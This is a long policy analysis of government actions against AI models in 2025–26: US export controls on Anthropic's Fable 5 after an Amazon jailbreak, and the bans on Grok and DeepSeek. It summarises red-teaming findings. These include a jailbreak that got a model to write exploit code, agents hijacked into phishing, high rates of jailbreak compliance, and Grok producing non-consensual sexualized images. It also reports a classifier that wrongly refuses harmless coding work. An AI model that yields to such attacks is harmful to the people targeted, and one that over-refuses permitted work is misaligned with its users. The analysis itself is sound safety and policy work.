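According to press accounts, officials initially demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. If the government had held to that standard, Fable could not have returned, and no competing model could have stayed on sale.

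### How serious was the Amazon finding?

By Anthropic's account, the researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. When the company gave other models the same tasks, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on writing the exploit code succeeded, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities that make Mythos unusual.

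The company's first statement, on June 12, had been less complete. It mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention the code for exploiting one. Anthropic may not have had the full evidence that evening, since it said the government had described the jailbreak only verbally. But officials had some reason to think the company was downplaying the problem.

Anthropic's main outside support came from Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic had given her the research paper, and she wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. She found that the researchers had used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and that turning Fable's answers into working scripts took several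 manual steps. She did not consider this a bypass, because the model had only done ordinary defensive work. She argued that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at that work.

Moussouris is well qualified, but Anthropic chose her. Dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they argued that Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The signatories knew the field and used these models daily, but most could not judge the Amazon paper because they had not seen it.

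Administration officials gave a far more alarming description, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If that was true, the jailbreak was close to universal, and pulling the model was a reasonable response. The government has published no test results to support the claim.

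Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that the answers Amazon obtained were not especially dangerous. But because any competent model can find an easy flaw, the comparison does not show what the same method would have produced against a harder target. To find out, testers would have to try the method on Fable with a task that only Mythos can do. Anthropic said the method exposed no Mythos-only ability, but it did not publish such a test.

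The government could also point to Anthropic's own warnings. The company had said in April that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted by Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, said that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". Fable had the same abilities as Mythos, and its safeguards made them acceptable for the public, so any hole in those safeguards was bound to alarm officials who had believed the warning.

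The finding looks minor on the public evidence. Anthropic's comparison names specific models, so Amazon or the government could contradict it if it were wrong, and neither has publicly done so. But officials did not have that comparison on June 12. They had a report from a major investor in Anthropic, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and the NSA's view that the guardrails could fail.

### Rival models that stayed on sale

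The order named only Anthropic's two models. The table compares them with others that anyone could use at the time, based on Anthropic's tests.

| Model | Found the same vulnerabilities | Wrote the same demonstration | Covered by the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes, after the bypass | Yes, after the bypass | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not stated | Yes | No |
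| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.7 | Yes | Yes | No |

An administration official told Axios that the other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. This standard is coherent, since a jailbreak matters more when the model is stronger.

The standard is hard to apply. Axios had reported in May that GPT-5.5 already matched the first version of Mythos, and the government never published the tests that placed Fable and Mythos 5 above the threshold and GPT-5.5 below it. Several competing models also had looser safeguards than Fable, so a user might not have needed to jailbreak them. If the government was worried about what hackers could do that weekend, it needed to compare the models as released, with their safeguards in place. Fable was probably among the safer models by that measure.

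Officials restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 two weeks later, so the capability standard did apply to more than one company.

### Why the government acted

The public explanations for the order differed. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence. Sacks blamed Amodei's refusal to fix the jailbreak. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reported that when a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler referred to CAISI, the department's testing center.

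CAISI's reported assessment is awkward for him. Anthropic says the center's researchers tested both the original safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is the company's summary, and the researchers may have reached this view after June 12. Strong safeguards can also still have a vulnerability. But if the summary is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the protections that officials considered too weak to leave in use.

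There is good evidence that the fear was real. According to *The Washington Post*, as summarized by Herrera and Nolan, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable launched. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would get access to Mythos, many of them abroad, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a global telecoms company soon after the government asked, but the incident damaged trust.

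Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over that case, a couple of weeks before it used them. The Amazon report therefore reached people who already had export controls in mind and already doubted Anthropic's control over its customers. This would explain why they acted within a day. It would also explain why the order included Mythos 5, since a jailbreak of Fable could not account for that.

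The White House may also have acted because it suspected a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos, but the evidence for this reason is much weaker. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) attributes the claim to one unnamed person. It is unclear how officials learned of the possible access. Anthropic said officials never mentioned Chinese access when discussing the jailbreak and the controls, which would be a strange omission if it was a main reason for the order.

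The decision was also hasty. Kessler confirmed that the departments of State, Defense and Energy had not formally reviewed the letter, which is not required for letters of this type. Axios' sources described "a blunt instrument being hastily deployed instead of a scalpel". Officials withdrew the worldwide restriction less than three weeks later, after Anthropic had blocked one jailbreak method and made some promises. A few days of joint testing before the order might have achieved the same result without a shutdown. Waiting would have been dangerous only if the jailbreak gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, and nobody had yet established whether it did.

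The administration's earlier conflict with Anthropic raised doubts about the motive for the order. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, questioned whether security was the real reason, noting that the administration had weakened other export controls while "making no secret of its hostility toward Anthropic". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme caution about national security.

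Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, and some facts support him. The White House had been repairing relations with Anthropic since April, and one official complained that those who wanted to give the company another chance now felt betrayed. No internal document like Michael's Pentagon memo has emerged to connect the order to Anthropic's public statements.

Politics still affected how officials judged the dispute. They told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by publicly dismissing the Amazon report and by enlisting an expert they considered a "radical Democrat", though her party has no bearing on whether her analysis was right. Anthropic did both after the order, so neither can have caused it. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that an "attitude fix" might be enough if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to jailbreak.

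A developer's attitude has some bearing on safety, because a government that relies on the developer to report and fix flaws in its own models has reason to worry when its first response is that there is no real problem. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of Trump's June 2 executive order, and they accused the company of failing to "honor" it. But compliance with the order was voluntary, and Anthropic says it received explicit approval to release Fable.

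The evidence is consistent with officials acting too quickly on a genuine fear, and with distrust from earlier disputes making them less willing to listen. It does not establish that they were retaliating against Anthropic. But even if they did not want to punish the company, the government applied an unwritten standard to a company it disliked, so outsiders could not check whether it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

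### The new classifier and its cost

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognize the behavior described in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that method in more than 99% of cases, and that the responses in the remaining cases contain too little detail to help an attacker.

The figure applies to only one method, and an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would give an attacker about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic's monitoring might catch a user who kept trying, so the protection depends on that monitoring as well as on the classifier.

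Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier refuses more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that coding and debugging are the daily work of people who protect computer systems. Most of their employers will never qualify for Mythos, so they have to rely on Fable. She also thought every American AI developer was now under pressure to make its filters oversensitive to avoid a similar order, while attackers could turn to foreign models.

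When the classifier blocks a request, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. An attacker who wanted only what Amazon's researchers obtained might therefore get it from Opus 4.8 even after the classifier blocks the request.

The best safety argument for the change is that the method let users get inside the margin, and somebody might have developed it further. A large margin protects against dangerous requests only if users cannot easily get inside it. Anthropic would probably have tightened the filter eventually for this reason. But it had called the finding benign on June 12 and had already received many complaints that Fable refused too much. It is hard to believe that Anthropic would have accepted more wrongful refusals so soon if its most capable public model had not been offline.

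### The commitments of June 30

Anthropic announced four commitments to the government on the day the controls ended. It said they combined existing work with new proposals. It did not label which was which, but the wording gives a rough idea.

| Commitment | Already in place | Apparently new |
|---|---|---|
| Early access | Nearly two years of government testing before release | Wider access for major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff assigned to help the testers |
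| Information sharing | Cooperation with several agencies | Quick notice of significant jailbreaks, new safeguards for officials to test, and threat reports before publication |
| Joint research | Smaller joint projects on AI security | Dedicated teams and a "significant" amount of computing power |
| Industry standard | Public support for regulation of all leading developers | Work with the government and competitors on a voluntary standard |

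Early access mostly extended a practice that Anthropic had long defended, and the June 2 order had already set up a similar voluntary review. The promise to share safeguards addresses what went wrong more directly. Before June, officials could learn from a third party that a safeguard had failed but had no agreed way to check how serious the failure was. Testers who already know the safeguards can check this faster.

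Anthropic's promise of computing power and research teams has little to do with the Amazon report, and looks more like part of a settlement than a lesson from evidence. Government testers do need both, because large-scale testing is expensive, but nothing in the incident showed that a shortage of computing power had caused it. Anthropic did not say how much it would provide, so outsiders cannot measure whether it keeps the promise.

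Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing at the start of June, and *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) pointed out that investors would worry about the government being able to turn off its models at will. Lutnick's letter said Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. These commitments were less voluntary than they looked, because Commerce could bring back the controls if the company fell short.

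Some of these promises might improve safety even if they were made under pressure. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the episode could discourage AI companies from being transparent with the government. A developer that finds a modest flaw in its own model now knows that reporting it early may lead to a repair or to a 90-minute deadline.

### A scale for jailbreaks

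Much of the June dispute came down to whether the word "jailbreak" described an emergency. Anthropic responded by drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can already do.
- Breadth: how many different offensive tasks it works for.
- Ease of weaponization: how little skill and effort it takes to turn the result into an attack.
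- Discoverability: how easily somebody else could find or obtain the method.

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on capability gain, because weaker models could do the same. It would also score low on breadth, and the manual steps Moussouris described would keep its weaponization score down. It might score higher on discoverability, since Anthropic had told officials that the jailbreak was relatively simple. The total would suggest repairing the flaw promptly but not recalling the models.

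The administration would have disputed the first two scores, and the scale has no rule for who decides them. A developer has an incentive to rate its own flaws as minor, and a rival or hostile official may have an incentive to rate them as serious. A fair result would require an independent tester with access to both the method and the model.

Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools creates another problem. As competitors release more dangerous models, a jailbreak of any one model adds less, so its score falls even though the public is no safer. The measure is sensible for deciding whether to withdraw a single product, because withdrawing one with a low score would achieve little, but it is a poor guide to whether the whole industry's safeguards are good enough.

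For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promised to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirmed the severity. It also set up round-the-clock monitoring of reports and a program for outside researchers to submit jailbreaks. The proposal did not specify the score at which a government should step in, the question that had divided the two sides.

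### Customers, foreign staff and allies

Customers lost Fable 5 for nearly three weeks, though Anthropic's older models kept working. Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23 to overturn the order. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had been using Mythos through Glasswing to find and repair flaws in their own software. They lost Mythos 5 while that work was under way.

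Anthropic's foreign employees could not lawfully use their own company's best models until June 26. The AI researcher Gary Marcus expected the order to lead many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories to return to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed ways to check users' nationality, since few had ever had reason to check it before.

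The order showed allied governments how easily Washington could cut off their access to the models. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost that access within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Al Carns, a British member of Parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

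The partial approval on June 26 did not help them, because every organization on the list was American. They regained access to the public model, Fable, when it returned on July 1, but Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos for its international partners. For several weeks, an order meant to keep hacking tools from hostile states also denied defensive tools to friendly ones, including their AI safety institutes, which help to test such models.

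### The legal question no court answered

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, the tool Commerce had used on Nvidia's chips in 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), applying one to an AI model used over the internet was new in two ways. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled item. It had also told companies in published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred.

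Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can still train a copy of the model on its answers to millions of questions, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument would succeed, because the same rules do not treat sharing ordinary compiled software with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

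The letter's scope was another weakness. One of the two provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order also covered people with no such connection, such as a Canadian paralegal. The other provision gives Commerce more discretion, because it allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown accepted that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis but found no precedent for a worldwide restriction on those grounds.

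Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue. Legion LegalTech dropped its case after the models came back online, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As a result, no judge ruled on whether the Commerce Department had the power it claimed.

Officials have continued to rely on that power. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, which is supposed to be voluntary. In October, Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called export controls an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). His example was Anthropic, which he said had come under controls within two hours of refusing to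 pull back a jailbroken model.

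## Government blocks on Grok and DeepSeek

Governments outside the United States have little say over how an American or Chinese company trains its models, but they can block access within their own borders. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked xAI's chatbot Grok because people were using it to make sexualized images of real women and children. Both restored access within about three weeks, after xAI's social network, X, added safeguards. Governments had started restricting the Chinese company DeepSeek a year earlier, mainly because they worried about data going to China. For most of those restrictions, governments did not specify what change would end them, and the restrictions had little visible effect on DeepSeek's models.

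### How Grok's images led to the blocks

In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit pictures with Grok. A user could reply to a stranger's photo asking Grok to put her in a bikini, and the result would appear publicly under the original post. The images often showed real women and minors, and some were violent, according to Storyboard18's *Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok over surge in non-consensual AI-generated sexual imagery*.

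The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group, which Musk's company had sued in 2023, extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images. But even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have made about 300,000 sexualized images in that time.

Malaysia's communications regulator first sent notices to X and xAI on January 3 and 8 asking them to fix the problem, according to Newswav's *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026). In a statement quoted by Marketing-Interactive, the regulator said X's replies relied on users to report harmful images and "failed to address the inherent risks" of the tool's design. A reporting system can remove an image only after somebody has made and shared it. The regulator wanted safeguards that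 would stop Grok from making the image at all.

xAI's first restriction was to limit image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. This reduced the number of people who could make the images and tied each of them to a payment, which might deter some. But it left a dangerous feature available to anyone willing to pay, and people could still use Grok's separate app. Indonesia blocked Grok two days later. Its communications ministry said it wanted to protect women, children and the wider public from fake pornography, and asked X to explain itself, according to China Daily's *Musk’s Grok AI blocked in Indonesia, Malaysia over sexual images* (2026).

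| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 3 | Malaysia sends its first notice to X and xAI |
| January 7 | X sends its first reply to Malaysia |
| January 8 | Malaysia sends a second notice. The European Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok. xAI limits image tools on X to paying users |
| January 9 | X sends its second reply to Malaysia |
| January 10 | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| January 11 | Malaysia blocks Grok |
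| January 12 | Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opens a formal investigation of X |
| January 14 | California's attorney general opens an investigation. X announces that Grok will no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing |
| January 15 | The Philippines announces a ban |
| January 21 | Malaysian officials meet representatives of X |
| January 23 | Malaysia restores access |
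| January 26 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |
| February 1 | Indonesia restores access, with conditions |

### What the blocks achieved

The subscription limit was already in place before the first block. The stronger safeguard followed on January 14, four days after that block, and covered all users of the Grok account on X, including paying ones. X also said it would stop Grok from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear in places where this was illegal. On January 12, Berry (2026) reported in *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* that xAI had still done little to solve the problem, so the company moved quickly once the blocks began.

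X also faced pressure from Britain and California that week. Ofcom, the British regulator, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and can ask a court to cut off a service that keeps breaking the law. California announced its investigation the same day X announced its change. Indonesia is one of X's larger markets by number of users, but Britain and California probably worried the company's lawyers more. The timing is consistent with governments together having forced the change, but it does not show how much the blocks by Indonesia and Malaysia contributed.

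Malaysia had said Grok would stay blocked until X put in place effective safeguards for women and children. It lifted the block after X, according to the regulator, "confirmed that the required security measures have been implemented" (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026). Indonesia lifted its block based on a letter in which X listed the steps it had taken, but Indonesia reserved the right to block Grok again.

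Both governments therefore relied heavily on the company's own account. Daily Tribune's *Malaysia lifts Grok ban* (2026) asked whether the Philippine government would check that X had added the safeguards it promised. In late January, Reuters reporters uploaded photos of themselves and their colleagues and asked Grok to alter them, often telling it that the person pictured had not consented. Grok produced sexualized images in response to 29 of 43 prompts. The reporters were in Britain and the United States, so Grok might have responded differently in Malaysia, but the test shows that a company's claim to have fixed a safeguard is poor evidence that the safeguard works.

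Malaysia could have tested the fix easily. A few officials with ordinary accounts could have tried several hundred requests on photos of consenting colleagues, before and after the change, and published how often Grok complied. They would not have needed the model's weights or secret benchmarks, because anyone who asks for the harmful output can see it.

American officials took a different view of Grok. On January 12, the day after Malaysia blocked it, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks. In February, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems. A State Department official warned that the United States might respond if Britain banned X.

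Grok's editing of images to undress strangers was relevant to whether xAI tested its products before release and fixed them promptly when they failed, which any buyer would want to know. This applied to the Pentagon even though it was not buying Grok to edit images, and the model may still summarize intelligence reports well. A few weeks later, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because its limits might obstruct lawful use. Grok's safeguards had failed by allowing too much, and there is no public sign that this slowed its adoption.

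### The restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its R1 model on January 20, 2025, and gave away the weights. Its free app soon became the most downloaded in the United States, and governments began restricting it within days.

| Government | Date | What it restricted | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 30, 2025 | DeepSeek's processing of Italian users' personal data | Inadequate answers about what it collected and stored in China |
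| Taiwan | January 31, 2025 | Use by public agencies and critical infrastructure | Information security and data sent to China |
| Australia | February 4, 2025 | Government systems and devices | Unacceptable security risk |
| South Korea | February 2025 | Computers at the foreign, trade and defense ministries | Data collection and possible leaks |
| Texas, New York and Virginia | January and February 2025 | State government devices | Data security, foreign surveillance and, in New York, censorship |
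| US civilian agencies | July 24, 2026 | Buying or using DeepSeek products | Chinese access to data, and possible flaws in the app and models |

Italy's order was the only one in the table that protected ordinary users. The data protection authority had asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored that data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called the reply completely insufficient and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. In 2023, OpenAI had made changes to satisfy the same authority.

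The other governments mostly protected their own computers. Some US states went further than banning the app on official phones. One governor's order also covered contractors using state equipment and anybody using a state-run wireless network, according to LexBlog. In the first weeks, the Navy and NASA told their staff not to use DeepSeek. No rule covered all US civilian agencies until the Department of Homeland Security issued one in July 2026, which it did not publish until October.

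DHS used FASCSA, the 2018 supply chain law under which the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic. It relied on a different part of the law, which lets a council of agencies recommend an exclusion. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes the main reasons. DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government "extensive authority" to access private companies' systems, and prompts from officials could reveal useful intelligence. DHS also wrote that the models "may contain malware".

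Agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and anything other companies have built on them, or ask for an exception within 60 days. If DHS counted from July 24, the 60 days ended about four weeks before the order became public. Agencies could have received the order directly, but a software supplier that had built a product on DeepSeek may not have known it was losing its government customers.

*US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) noted that DHS's order leaves private businesses and individuals free to use DeepSeek. By June, a government panel had approved a much harsher measure, which would add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List and so restrict American exports to them. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration held off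 to avoid friction with Beijing. That report appeared on June 17, when Anthropic's Fable 5 had been offline for five days. Unlike DeepSeek, Anthropic had no powerful government behind it that could retaliate.

### What CAISI measured

The early restrictions rested mostly on where DeepSeek kept its data and on Chinese law. In September 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, published evidence about the models themselves. It compared three DeepSeek models with several American ones and reported large differences:

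- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on leading US models to follow malicious instructions that had nothing to do with the user's task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.
- That model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.
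- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the US models did.
- The best US model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

The jailbreak and hijacking results are the most useful for safety because testers can reproduce the failures. A company that lets an agent built on the model read its email would be taking a real risk, wherever it runs the model. The capability comparison is little evidence about safety, and a less capable model would normally be less useful to an attacker.

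CAISI had a political role in this work. Lutnick, whose department runs it, presented the results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But private researchers had already found something similar. In January 2025, Cisco tested R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and the model blocked none of them. The same method succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1, an open model from the American company Meta, and 26% of the time against an early version of OpenAI's o1.

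Cisco's results suggest that some developers outside China also have weak safeguards. A government that wanted to keep easily jailbroken models out of its systems could set a maximum failure rate and apply it to every supplier. In 2025, that rule would have excluded both R1 and Llama 3.1.

CAISI's results did not show that DeepSeek was sending anybody's data to the Chinese government, which was the fear behind most of the bans. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had gone further in April 2025, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*. It said DeepSeek sent Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a company that the US government had designated a Chinese military company. This establishes that Beijing could obtain the data by this route, but not that it has.

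### Why a ban leaves the weights behind

DeepSeek runs an app and website that send every prompt to its computers. It also gives away models, and a company that copies the weights onto its own servers can run them without any connection to DeepSeek.

A government can block DeepSeek's service by ordering app stores to remove the app or internet providers to stop traffic to the service. Neither measure deletes model weights that people have already downloaded, and DeepSeek could not delete them either, because it has no access to the copies. Other websites can also host the weights, and users can alter them and share the altered versions.

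The reasons governments gave for restricting DeepSeek apply unequally to the service and the weights.

| Concern | DeepSeek's app or website | Weights on somebody else's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and personal data reach China | Yes | No, unless the new operator sends them there |
| Security flaws in DeepSeek's app | Yes | No |
| Slanted or censored answers | Yes | Often, because some of this comes from training |
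| Easy to jailbreak or hijack | Yes | Yes, unless the operator adds protection |
| A hidden flaw planted in training | Possible | Possible |

In May 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told senators that the company did not let its employees use the DeepSeek app, citing the danger that data would go to China. But Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers, running it on its own servers. Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 to answer questions that China censors and released the new weights under another name. Operators can therefore reduce some of the risks in the lower half of the table, but they can also make them worse by removing any safeguards the developer added.

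DHS tried to address this by including other companies' products in its order. Suppose a small firm downloads a DeepSeek model, retrains it on help-desk conversations, renames it and sells it to an agency as part of a ticketing system. The order covers that product, but the agency sees only the ticketing system. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) called third-party products a major tracking challenge. An honest supplier will disclose what it used if the agency asks, but it may not know if it carelessly bought the component from another company.

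### The House report on Chinese models

By late 2026, Congress was as worried about downloaded models as about DeepSeek's app. On November 20, Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair two House committees, released a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their committees had been investigating since April (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026). The report's examples are Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) wrote in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for tasks such as customer assistance, coding and inventory.

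The chairmen found that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as leading American ones. They compared the trend to small carriers' purchases of Huawei equipment, which continued after Congress warned about it. Replacing that equipment later cost billions of dollars. They argued that a model could be harder to remove because users can adapt and rename it without disclosing where it came from.

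The concerns about dependence are plausible for future models. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licenses, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that already has the weights could keep running them but might not get the next version. The Pentagon had a similar problem with Anthropic, whose current model it could run without the company's help.

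The chairmen's most worrying evidence on safety concerns hacking. An American developer reported in September that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public five months earlier. The chairmen said anyone can remove an open model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing time. They also cited attacks on several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek's service on their computers 20 months earlier, but that could not stop an attacker from running the model elsewhere.

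The report's 12 recommendations include an American program to build open models, a "bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The bill of materials would help agencies find the renamed model in the ticketing system. The ban would protect the government from a model with a hidden flaw, but criminals could still download Zhipu's model. Replacing it with an equally capable American open model would not solve that problem, because criminals could download the American model just as easily.

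The chairmen had an economic aim as well as a security one. Their press release accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models (House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). Both aims can be legitimate, but a rule designed to help American developers sell more would not necessarily make anyone safer.

The administration had acted on some of this before the report came out. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused DeepSeek and five other companies of copying abilities from American models on a huge scale, and in mid-November the administration restricted remote access to advanced American chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). By early December, there was no public sign that the administration had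 adopted the report's main proposals, and private companies could still use Chinese models.

### Excluding a company because of its country

Governments can justify a ban based on nationality without evidence that the company has done anything wrong. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organizations to support state intelligence work, and DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, has no independent court in which to challenge a demand, so its executives' good intentions would offer little protection. By the time a government had proof of spying, its data could already have been taken. A government also gives up little by choosing another chatbot for its own staff.

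This reasoning is strongest for the app, since China's government can order DeepSeek to hand over the data it holds. It is weaker for weights on an American server, where Beijing would have had to influence the model's training in advance. Moolenaar nonetheless said in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) that his proposed No Adversarial AI Act would ban all models from "foreign adversary" countries from federal systems. Such a ban is simple to administer, but it applies even if an agency runs the model safely.

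Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called the government's approach "country-agnostic" and said it concerned only the risk to government systems. In practice, the risk he described is hard to separate from DeepSeek's nationality, because it depended largely on which government could give the company orders.

A ban based on a company's nationality also gives the company no reason to make its product safer. Such a ban would still apply to DeepSeek if it encrypted its app properly and its models resisted every jailbreak that CAISI tried. There is no public sign that the bans on government devices led DeepSeek to change its training or move its servers.

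### Conditions that DeepSeek could meet

DeepSeek made changes when regulators asked for something specific. In February 2025, South Korea's data protection commission suspended new downloads of the app but let existing users continue. It found that DeepSeek had sent users' data abroad without their consent, and had sent their prompts to an affiliate of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner. DeepSeek stopped sending the prompts there and revised its privacy policy for Korean users. Downloads resumed in late April.

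Italy's competition authority also investigated whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false, and closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings. Both changes concerned data and disclosure, and neither made the model harder to misuse.

Setting a clear condition did not always get a company to comply. In May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner told DeepSeek to stop unlawfully sending Germans' data to China or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, and in June she reported the app to Apple and Google. To comply while keeping its servers in China, the company would have had to show that the data had protection there equivalent to Europe's, which no privacy policy could guarantee. South Korea, by contrast, had asked for changes that DeepSeek could make by itself.

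X's position in Malaysia and Indonesia was similar to DeepSeek's in South Korea, because the two governments could point to particular images and X could make Grok refuse to produce them. X also had more to lose than DeepSeek had from most of the bans on its app, because X sells advertising and subscriptions to the public. DeepSeek's app was free and a Chinese hedge fund had financed the company, so it lost almost nothing when public servants could not use the app at work.

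Even a country that DeepSeek badly needed would have had limited influence over models DeepSeek had already released. Malaysia could demand a new safeguard for Grok because xAI still ran the model on its own computers and could change it for every user at once. If DeepSeek had agreed to fix R1's vulnerability to jailbreaks, it could have done so in its app and its next model, but not in the copies already on other people's servers.

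## What changed in the companies' own safety rules

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, Anthropic released version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. The new version dropped the company's best-known safety promise, implied since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them safe. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* described the change as coming "in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure campaign". If the Pentagon caused it, this would be the clearest case of political pressure changing a developer's internal safety rules.

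### The old promise on pausing and the new one

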